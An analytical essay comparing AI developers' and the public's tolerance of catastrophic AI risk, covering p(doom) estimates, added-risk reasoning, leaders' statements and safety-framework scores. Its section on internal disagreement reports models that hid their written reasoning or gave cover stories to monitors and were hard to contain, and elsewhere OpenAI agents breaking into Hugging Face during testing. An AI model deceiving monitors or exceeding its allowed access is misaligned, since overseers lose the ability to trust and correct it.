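# Do AI developers accept more catastrophic risk than the public, and does the public know?

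## Risk tolerance, risk estimates and how two groups can be compared

Frontier AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and a few others) build the most capable general AI models. Several people who lead or work at them think there is at least a 10% chance that the technology will end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. They continue to build it. Perhaps AI developers will take gambles that most people would refuse. Developers with ordinary attitudes to risk would also keep building if they expected someone else to build the technology regardless, or if most of them privately thought the danger was far smaller than the well-known estimates.

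Those numbers reached a wide audience in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected several of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has given estimates as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Such a number is informally called p(doom), meaning someone's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The figures are hard to compare because definitions and time spans vary. Hubinger's covers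 extinction within ten years, while Amodei's, as Axios gives it, has no end date and could include disasters that leave most people alive.

Axios adds that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites two regulatory limits that are far lower. The US aviation limit for failures that would prevent a safe landing is one in a billion per flight-hour, and British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, a hundred times the British limit, and the harm would be everyone's death. However, Hubinger's 10% is a guess about what will happen, not a limit on acceptable risk like the regulators' figures, so it doesn't show how much risk Hubinger would accept.

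### Estimates, thresholds and added risk

A risk estimate is how likely a person thinks a harm is. Risk tolerance, or the acceptance threshold, is the highest probability of that harm the person would accept for a given benefit.

Medical researchers measure such thresholds and call them "maximum acceptable risk". In *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, a study of people with the blood cancer multiple myeloma, patients who were willing to trade risk against benefit would accept up to an 8% chance of dying from a treatment in return for two more years without relapse. That figure assumes only minor limits on daily life and no risk of a hospital stay from severe side effects. It is the risk these patients would accept, not an estimate of how dangerous the treatment is. It also depends on the benefit, and would presumably be lower if the treatment offered six months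 instead of two years.

Much of the argument among people who worry about AI concerns risk estimates and barely addresses risk tolerance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, interprets Amodei as believing that good choices could make the risk very small without much international coordination. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk that small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably a deal with China. Two people who would accept the same level of risk could still disagree about this.

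If the risk depends on who builds and how, a company deciding whether to continue needs two estimates, one for each branch of the decision. The difference between them is the added risk:

added risk = (risk if the company builds the system) − (risk if it does not and others carry on)

The result can be negative. Under a simple decision rule, a person goes ahead when the added risk they perceive is no greater than their acceptance threshold. That threshold depends on how they weigh benefits against losses, which economists have tried to calculate.

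Anthropic's policy now follows much the same reasoning. Its earlier safety framework (a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them) committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces that commitment, on the ground that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy allows for "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a system's risks are relatively lower given the risks other companies' systems pose anyway. Added risk is slightly broader because it also includes a company's effect on its rivals, who may rush to match a strong release or may use the company's safety research.

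### Three employees who all keep building

A, B and C are hypothetical employees of frontier AI companies. A thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20%, but that it would be 22% if A's company stopped building AI, because less careful rivals would take the lead. B thinks the chance is 0.1% and would accept 1%. C thinks it is 20%, expects that nobody else would build the technology if C's company didn't, and would accept 25%.

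| | Risk if the company builds | Risk if it stops | Added risk | Acceptance threshold | What going ahead shows about tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 22% | −2 points | Could be zero | Nothing |
| B | 0.1% | About 0% | 0.1 points | 1% | At least 0.1% |
| C | 20% | About 0% | 20 points | 25% | At least 20% |

All three build AI, but only C shows a high tolerance for risk. A would build even with a threshold of zero, because A believes building is safer than not building. An outsider who knows only that both A and C build AI and what their p(doom) is cannot tell which of them has the high tolerance. The outsider would also need to ask what each thinks the risk would be if the company stopped, which interviewers seldom do.

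The example involves the difference between stated tolerance, which a person reports, and revealed tolerance, which an observer infers from what the person does. Someone's conduct shows only that they will accept at least as much added risk as they believe they are taking. Companies seldom state a figure for their tolerance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found no AI developer that explicitly set a risk tolerance as a probability and severity of harm. Developers set one implicitly through their choice of safeguards, and most outsiders could not tell what it was. (That paper uses "risk tolerance" to mean the level of risk society will accept, which it says regulators should set democratically. Here it means the level a person will accept.) *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly argues that a developer whose policy refers vaguely to "acceptable"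 risk will still operate with some tolerance, so it should publish the maximum.

Developers' motives further complicate any inference about their risk tolerance. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians (openparliament.ca), the AI researcher David Krueger said their reasons include the belief that somebody else will build the technology if they don't, the desire to make a lot of money and, for some, a wish to usher in a new species. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that the personal downside of running such a risk can be small compared with the personal benefits, even for someone who cares unusually much about humanity's future, and that expecting others to build such systems makes the harm from one's own contribution look even smaller.

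A's reasoning is coherent, but one of its weak points is that it compares only two options, building and stopping alone. A commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that a lab's decision to continue at 10% extinction risk depends on the alternatives, and that the likely alternative is another lab building the same thing. But the commenter observes that many people end the argument there by assuming that the capable actors could never coordinate. Krueger thinks that assumption is the developers' mistake.

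Suppose three companies employ only people like A. Each believes that stopping alone would raise the risk from 20% to 22%, but they might also all believe that stopping together would lower it to 2%. Each then has a reason to keep building and a reason to campaign for everyone to slow down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best separate choice leaves all of them worse off. Axios applied the term to the AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leo Gao, who was on OpenAI's technical staff, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" and argued that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. His argument fits A's position, though he may not share A's numbers.

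So a company's added risk differs from the industry's total risk, and a fair comparison has to use the same one for both groups. A member of the public who would accept a 1% chance of extinction from AI is probably thinking of the industry's total risk. That 1% can't be fairly compared with A's minus 2 points or A's 20%, because those figures are answers to different questions.

Counting only added risk is also convenient for developers, and outsiders can hardly check their estimates. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers measure this marginal risk against various baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. When each company compares itself with the others, total risk can rise without any single step looking large. Benefits should also be counted only to the extent that the company adds to them. If a rival would deliver the same cures a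 few months later, A's company adds only those months, and A should accept less risk for them.

### Who the groups are

"Leaders" are the founders, chief executives and other senior executives of frontier AI companies, who can decide to train or release a model. "Researchers" covers at least three populations: alignment and safety staff at those companies, capabilities staff (who make the models more powerful), and AI researchers in universities and the rest of industry. "The public" means adults in a given country, ideally a representative sample. Hinton left Google in 2023 and is not among the current builders, so his p(doom) is evidence about the danger but not about anyone's willingness to keep building AI.

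Alignment and capabilities researchers should be considered separately because their decisions differ as well as their opinions. An alignment researcher may think catastrophe is 20% likely and expect their own work to reduce that risk, even if the company as a whole increases it. A capabilities researcher can't say this as easily. An executive is responsible for the whole company's effect on the risk and usually owns part of the company.

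Public warnings come disproportionately from people whose job is to study the danger, such as Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising highly capable AI systems. Marks believes that concern generally rises with seniority, Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). That is an insider's impression, which a survey of staff by rank could test.

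By contrast, when AI researchers at large were asked an open question about what worried them most, only 3% of the 3,718 answers named existential risk (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). The proportion was similar in universities and industry. These answers don't measure how likely researchers think extinction is, since someone who puts it at 10% might still name misuse as their main worry. Even so, using these researchers as a stand-in for Anthropic's alignment team would give a badly wrong picture of the frontier companies. Experts also disagree with one another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts because many are sceptical of research on catastrophic AI risk.

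### What "the public knows" could mean

Four separate pieces of knowledge are easy to run together:

1. AI could be catastrophic.
2. The people building it think so.
3. They are going ahead anyway.
4. They accept more risk than most people would.

A pollster would need separate questions to find out whether people know that the head of an AI company fears AI, whether they believe such fears are sincere, and whether they understand that the companies are proceeding with the danger unresolved. A person may fear AI because of films and have no idea that the head of an AI company shares the fear. Another may have heard the executives' warnings and dismissed them as marketing, as some critics do. Everyone can see that the companies are still building, but a third person may assume that a firm worried about extinction must have solved the problem or must answer to a regulator.

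Unlike the other claims, the claim that developers accept more risk than the public may be false. If most developers resemble A or B, anyone who comes to believe it is mistaken.

### The study that would settle the comparison

The cleanest test would ask both groups the same question about acceptable risk, with the same benefits attached. Cancer researchers have done this many times with doctors and patients, and *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) reviews 37 such studies. In E. D. Kennedy's 2018 Canadian study of low rectal cancer, 363 physicians and 50 patients considered what chance of the tumour growing back locally within five years they would accept to forgo major surgery. The physicians' threshold was 5% and the patients' was 20%. J. Y. Lee's 2017 Korean study of skipping lymph node removal in endometrial cancer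 found almost no gap, with thresholds of 2.75% for physicians and 3% for patients.

Fernández, Lázaro-Quintela and colleagues (2022), in *Preferences for Renal Cell Carcinoma Pharmacological Treatment*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They asked 105 Spanish kidney cancer patients and 67 oncologists to choose between the same pairs of imaginary treatments, which differed in survival gain, risk of serious side effects, quality of life, method of administration and cost. From these choices they estimated how much weight each group gave to a month of survival and to a percentage point of risk, then divided the first by the second. Patients would accept a rise of 3.0 percentage points in the risk of serious side effects for one more month of survival, and oncologists would accept a rise of 4.2.

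Survival gain also carried more of the total weight in the oncologists' choices, 54.7% against 43.6%. A group can have a higher threshold because it values the benefit more, even if it is just as concerned about the harm. This matters for AI because people expect different benefits from it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A voter who expects mainly job losses and higher power bills would reject risks that Amodei might accept, even if the two were equally cautious.

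So an AI version would have to specify the terms. It might ask respondents to suppose that a project will cure most major diseases within ten years, that everyone will share in the gains, and that nobody else will build the system if this project stops. It would then ask for the highest chance of human extinction at which they would want the project to go ahead. The researchers would supply and vary the probabilities so that respondents' own p(doom) did not affect their answers. They would ask separately for that estimate and for respondents' views of what happens if one company stops. Respondents would also need to be able to answer "none". In the myeloma study, some patients simply minimised the risk of dying from treatment, and its researchers calculated thresholds only for those who would trade.

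Sampling would be harder because staff would need anonymity from their employers, and the researchers would have to report executives, alignment staff and capabilities staff separately. They would also need to allow for ordinary differences between the groups, since professional outlook may not explain all of a gap. The Spanish oncologists averaged 42 years of age and the patients 66, and Kennedy's physicians answered by post while the patients were interviewed face to face. The medical parallel is also limited because an oncologist does not die of a patient's treatment, whereas extinction would kill the developers along with everyone else. Unlike the public, developers have a salary, shares and a place in history if the gamble succeeds, so the researchers should ask them a second time with those rewards removed.

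## What company leaders and staff say about the risk

Without such a study, the nearest evidence is what AI leaders have said in interviews, blog posts and open letters. Interviewers usually ask them for a p(doom), so most of their remarks are risk estimates.

In September 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom), which *Amodei on AI* (Axios, 2025) defines as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term and answered a looser question, giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". These figures leave no room for a mixed outcome, so they were probably a rough impression. In July 2023 he had told Fortune (2023) that there was "maybe 10% or 20%" risk "that this will go wrong". In another interview, quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, he put the chance that "something goes quite catastrophically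 wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. *Making Sense of the Death Race* is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) would kill everyone. The wording varies so much that the higher figure in 2025 needn't mean Amodei had become more worried.

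At a conference in March 2024, Musk said there was "some chance that [AI] will end humanity", according to The Hans India's *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity*. He agreed with Hinton that the chance was about 10% or 20% "or something like that", but thought the probable good scenario outweighed the bad one. He didn't explain where the number came from.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a much wider range in a 2011 interview that *Making Sense of the Death Race* also quotes. Assuming that something like human-level AI arrives, he put the chance of human extinction within a year of its arrival at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". A former head of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team gave an even wider range, with a p(doom) of more than 10% and less than 90%.

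Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has changed his emphasis more than once. The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on AI and capitalism, traced his statements up to late 2024. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed* (Shin, 2023) treats that remark as at least partly a joke. By March 2023 he was "a little bit scared" but dismissed the idea of an AI that plots world domination, calling ChatGPT "a tool that is very much in human control" (Good Morning America, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks*, 2023). Later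 that year he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct.

Altman sounded more worried in September 2026, after OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. "We are just sailing in unknown waters", he said in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), and he expected progress on safety to set the pace from then on. Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that his two main fears were losing control of AI alignment and too much concentration of power. When asked that July for the probability of AI wiping out humanity, he would not give one and said only that it probably wouldn't happen, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

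Google's executives have been similarly reluctant to give precise odds. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, said the odds of extinction were "not zero" and that anything more precise would be guessing (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). Sundar Pichai, Google's CEO, said in 2025 that he was optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

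| Speaker and date | Outcome | Time span | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Amodei, 2023 | "This will go wrong" | None given | "Maybe 10% or 20%" |
| Musk, 2024 | The end of humanity | None given | About 10% or 20% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Pichai, 2025 | p(doom) scenarios | None given | "Pretty high", no figure |
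| Altman, 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | None given | Declined to say |
| Ibrahim, 2026 | Human extinction | None given | "Not zero" |

A column for the highest risk each speaker would accept would be empty.

Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% covers the next three decades, according to Royle. Spread evenly, that is about 0.35% to 0.75% a year, less than the roughly 1% a year implied by Hubinger's estimate. The risk probably wouldn't be spread evenly, since most of it depends on when somebody builds a superintelligent system. The outcomes people have in mind vary just as much as the time periods. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in 2023 that by "existential risk" he meant "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed", a definition that a large war would meet.

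### Statements about acceptable risk

One person with a tie to a frontier company, Scott Aaronson, did say how much risk he would accept. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was spending a year at OpenAI as a visiting scientist, working on the theory of AI safety, according to his interview on the podcast AXRP (2023). He was not an executive and did not decide what OpenAI built.

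In February 2023 Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?*, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those have answers. He said his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. That is an acceptance threshold, though for an unusual benefit, which would include things like the true theory of quantum gravity and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Part of that benefit has already arrived, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which reports that an Anthropic mathematician has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased version of the company's Claude model. The remaining answers should be worth a little less risk to him than the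 full set was.

Some readers mistook Aaronson's 2% for his estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he pointed out that he had never said that. He then estimated the probability that the generative AI race would play a central causal role in human extinction, also at about 2%. He thought AI was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity, and he favoured continuing AI research "with extreme caution".

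If both figures are 2%, his support for continuing barely satisfies the decision rule. A commenter on the first post had already argued that no reasonable estimate could be below about 30%, so a Faust parameter of 2% would require him to oppose the technology. The two disagreed about the estimate, and nothing in the exchange suggests that the commenter was less tolerant of risk. Aaronson's figures also aren't exactly comparable. His threshold covers existential catastrophe in general, and he put the chance of one this century, from all causes, far above 2% even before AI. If AI is as likely to prevent extinction as to cause it, the added risk from AI could be zero or less.

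Remarks by company leaders are harder to interpret as thresholds. When Musk said the good scenario outweighed the bad, he may have meant that a 10% or 20% chance of ending humanity was worth taking, or only that the good scenario was more likely. Schmidt wrote in 2024 that AI might raise the baseline of human wealth and well-being, and that "just that possibility itself demands that we pursue it". He didn't say how large a danger would change his mind.

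Altman has talked in general terms about accepting harm from AI. Forster (2026), in *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, reported on an interview about the trade-offs he thinks people should accept in order to develop AI. According to the headline of Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future*, he said that "the world should accept some bad things happening". That quote doesn't specify a harm or a probability, and it would be unfair to read it as accepting a catastrophe. According to Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO, CTO on risks and how AI will reshape society*, an online summary of his March 2023 television interview, he also said he would push a button to slow AI down if necessary. This is a paraphrase, so it is weak evidence, and it doesn't specify what would make slowing down necessary.

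Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly holds a more radical view. *Making Sense of the Death Race* recounts a well-known argument in which Page told Musk that humans would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. The Obsolete Newsletter, citing several independent sources, reports that Page has privately dismissed efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction as "sentimental nonsense". These are other people's accounts of private conversations. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), has made a similar point publicly, asking whether it would be "so bad" if humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

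These views matter for the comparison with the public, but they reflect a different idea of what counts as a catastrophe more than a tolerance of risk. Most people would consider humanity's replacement by machines a catastrophe. If Page regards it as the next step in evolution, he might welcome it at any probability and still be very cautious about a disaster that left neither humans nor machines. In a survey limited to "extinction", he would wrongly appear reckless.

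### Amodei and Musk under the decision rule

Amodei's 25% estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps building. If he thinks the risk would be 26% without Anthropic, he is like A, the hypothetical employee who believes stopping would be more dangerous, and his threshold could be zero. If he thinks it would be 24%, he must accept an added risk of at least 1 percentage point. His conduct would show a tolerance of 25% only if he thought there would be no risk without Anthropic, which is implausible while OpenAI and Google are building similar systems. So we can't tell from the quotation alone whether Amodei tolerates more risk than an ordinary voter.

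In the interview where Amodei put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, he also stressed the 75% to 90% chance that everything would go fine. Yudkowsky and Soares think this suggests something about his attitude. *Making Sense of the Death Race* compares it with bridge engineering, where engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, and concludes that people at AI companies have become used to risks that a healthy engineering profession would never allow. This is a reasonable inference about the industry's culture, where people discuss p(doom) figures casually. The comparison works less well for one company's decision to build AI, because an engineer who refuses to build an unsafe bridge doesn't usually expect a rival to build a worse one in the same place.

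Musk has supplied the missing estimate, at least in words. Explaining in June 2025 why he had stopped "dragging my feet" on AI, he said he had realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. If the risk is 20% with xAI and 20% without it, his added risk is zero, and founding xAI reveals nothing about how much he would accept. (This assumes that another well-funded competitor doesn't make the race faster, which is debatable.)

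After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, Elon Musk said AI would most likely be good, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the alternative and would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Most people probably wouldn't find much consolation in witnessing the end of humanity, so if Musk does, he has a reason to accept more risk than they would. However, the remark was offhand and he attached no probability to it.

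### Disagreement inside the companies

In 2023 many of these leaders signed a one-sentence statement, issued by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to The Texas Orator's *Our Final Invention?* (2024), more than 350 people signed it, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Ibrahim also signed it.

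The statement has no probability in it. A person who thought the risk was 1% could sign, and so could one who thought it was 50%, whatever level either would accept. It does show that people within a single company can differ. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed, while Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said that June he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that rivals humans across the board.)

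In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and one current and one former Google DeepMind employee published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. The signatories listed loss of control over AI systems, possibly ending in human extinction, among the dangers, and argued that broad confidentiality agreements silenced the people best placed to hold the companies to account. They asked the companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent bodies, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. They were mainly concerned that outsiders couldn't find out what risk the companies were taking, and did not specify an acceptable level.

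By November 2026, disagreement had spread to whether Anthropic and OpenAI should release their newest models or train more of them. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought this could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

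One researcher told Mills that models smarter than their developers would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. The sources described early signs of this in the most advanced models, which had sometimes hidden their written reasoning or produced a cover story for the people monitoring them. Developers have relied on reading that reasoning to catch dangerous plans.

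The employees made two complaints about their executives. Several thought the executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which is a complaint about their risk estimates. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is closer to a complaint about how much risk they accept, or about their weighing benefits that only the company receives. An executive who accepted the same level of risk as the staff could provoke the first complaint but not the second.

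The first complaint also seems to conflict with the impression of Marks, the Anthropic researcher, that concern generally rises with seniority. Both could be true if Marks meant senior researchers and the employees meant chief executives, or if Anthropic and OpenAI differ.

The companies did not say in their replies how much risk they would accept. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when this was costly. It said it had already delayed the training of a recent model in order to improve security.

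This is good evidence that serious disagreement exists, but not of how common each view is. More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news report but few compared with the staff of two large companies, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. The employees were also discussing whether particular models were safe to release, and someone might oppose a release because they fear cyberattacks while thinking extinction very unlikely.

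At least in Aaronson's experience, disagreement was easier to discuss in OpenAI's earlier days. He wrote in *Should GPT exist?* that none of his colleagues there had sneered at the idea of shutting down AI development. They all called it an important point on the spectrum of opinion, although they obviously disagreed with it or they would have worked somewhere else.

### The charge that the warnings are marketing

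These warnings would be less informative if they were a way of selling AI. Critics on the left popularised the idea that executives talk up the risk of extinction to hype their products, postpone regulation or distract from the harm AI does now. The Obsolete Newsletter noted that Ted Cruz and JD Vance have also advanced versions of this idea.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, had insisted that his colleagues' fears were "not a marketing stunt". Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, responds in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a sincere, alarmist warning can still work as advertising, whether or not anyone intends it to. Serazio argues that companies seeking trillion-dollar stock market listings need investors to believe in extraordinarily powerful technology, and that an AI capable of wiping out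 civilisation could surely do some office work.

Serazio's argument gives no reason to think the published estimates are false. The cruder charge is that executives exaggerate them, and if that's correct, it weakens the case that developers are reckless. An executive who says 20% in public but believes 0.1% resembles B, the hypothetical employee who builds AI because the danger seems tiny. Such an executive would be misleading the public, but wouldn't be taking a gamble that the public would refuse. Critics therefore can't use the same p(doom) figures as evidence of both hype and a high tolerance for risk.

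The main reply to the cruder charge is that most of the people who would profit from hype play down the risk. In December 2024 The Obsolete Newsletter reviewed public statements by leading technology executives and found that Elon Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech firm to say explicitly that AI posed an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". In April 2024 he was more guarded, saying that nothing the industry would be working on over the next year was "in the ballpark" of such risks. Amazon's Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018 and said in 2023 that AI was much more likely to save humanity than destroy it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about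 it. Apple's Tim Cook avoided a question about extinction and called for regulation.

Talk of extinction attracts regulators, so these executives had a reason to keep quiet, and warning the public would be a strange way to avoid regulation. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, cited in the Obsolete Newsletter, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do the world harm. Google, OpenAI and Meta later opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules.

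The reply is a strong argument against a conspiracy by large technology firms, but a weaker defence of any particular company. Nvidia already has customers and little to gain from frightening people, whereas a new laboratory in 2015 was looking for money and talented staff. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that talk of the end of the world could then bring in tens of millions of dollars from funders who took it seriously. The newsletter's author thinks OpenAI has probably gained the most from hype about the danger. A commenter on the article went further, arguing that Altman's record fits someone who stressed extinction while it attracted support and played it down once safety became expensive.

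The author guesses that Altman believed what he wrote in 2015. An employee at one of the leading companies also told the author that concern about extinction was usually genuine. This is only one anonymous account, but the employee claimed to have discussed the matter privately with "basically everyone relevant".

In 2026, Altman promoted a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Mills reports that Amodei repeated his call to pace frontier development when Anthropic went public. These renewed warnings don't settle whether the two leaders are sincere, because anyone who honestly feared the technology would want limits, but a company preparing to sell shares might also like investors to hear how powerful its models are.

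Yudkowsky and Soares, who have spoken to many of the people running the leading laboratories, guess that some of them accept the arguments for danger in the abstract without really expecting to die. They see no grief or horror in a remark like Altman's about the end of the world and great companies. If they're right, executives may not base their decisions on the risk estimates they give interviewers. Yudkowsky and Soares also think those estimates are too low, and compare them to a first-time bridge builder's assurance that the project has at most a 20% chance of running into trouble.

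A more ordinary problem is that the remarks and estimates that get reported aren't representative. Journalists repeat striking numbers, often from the top of a range, so Musk's "10 per cent or 20 per cent or something like that" becomes "as high as 20%". People like Ibrahim, who refuse to guess, are left out of any average. Writers who want to show that the industry is reckless choose the most reckless remarks, which is why *Making Sense of the Death Race* includes Page's and Sutton's.

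Staff who resign or talk to reporters aren't a random sample either. Axios' *What if they're right?* (2025) counted at least ten people who had left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. The thousands who stayed may be less worried, but some may share those concerns and think they can do more good from inside, or fear losing their jobs if they speak up.

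## What company decisions and safety policies show

A company's decisions may be better evidence of its leaders' risk tolerance than their remarks are, because an executive risks little by giving an interview, whereas a company that delays a model can lose customers and its lead. Each decision limits what that tolerance could be. If executives release a model that they think adds 1 percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, they will accept at least 1 point for the benefits they expect. If they hold back a model that they think would add 3 points, they will accept less than 3 for similar benefits. With enough decisions like these, and the executives' own estimate of the added risk in each, an observer could narrow the range considerably.

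As with Amodei's 25%, the observer has to count only the added risk. Using the total can overstate how much risk executives accept when they release a model, but it can also hide their caution when they hold one back. If the executives put the total risk from AI at 20% and hold back a model that would have added 3 percentage points, an observer who used the total would miss that they refused an increase of only 3 points.

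Outsiders can see many of the decisions but hardly ever the estimates behind them.

### Limits in the safety frameworks

A company could publish its limit so that outsiders don't have to guess it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, examines the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria. A score of 0% means the company doesn't mention the matter, 10% means it barely acknowledges it, 50% means a decent treatment with important gaps, and 100% is the highest possible standard.

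Four of the criteria concern risk tolerance: whether the company describes the most harm it will accept from each kind of danger, combines that severity with a probability, has sought outside guidance or public input, and justifies departing from industry norms. The last column below combines them.

| Company | Whole framework | Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
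| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Under 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Under 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | Under 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | Under 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | Under 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | Under 10% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | Under 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | Under 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | Under 10% |

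No company paired a severity of harm with a probability. Most did better at describing unacceptable harm in words. Meta scored 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. Almost every company scored 0% for seeking outside guidance. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning research and information shared within the industry. None of the twelve documented how it set its risk tolerance, so the frameworks show no sign that any of them asked the public or a regulator how much risk was acceptable.

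These scores measure what companies have written, and a company may be stricter or laxer in practice. For example, the evaluators point out that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing test results it had committed to share. They also set a demanding standard, taken from aviation, nuclear power and other industries with decades of practice, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Most importantly, a low score here means that a company has not stated its limit, so a firm that would privately refuse a one-in-a-million risk and a firm that would accept any risk could both score zero.

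xAI came closest to a number. Its 2025 framework drew the line for misuse at "more than one hundred deaths" or $1 billion of damage, whether through weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. That is only half of an acceptance threshold. A one-in-ten chance of a hundred deaths is a very different gamble from a one-in-a-million chance, and xAI didn't specify which it would refuse, whereas aviation and nuclear regulators do put a probability on the failures they will allow. OpenAI also gave a severity without a probability. Its framework counts as severe harm "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic losses in the hundreds of billions.

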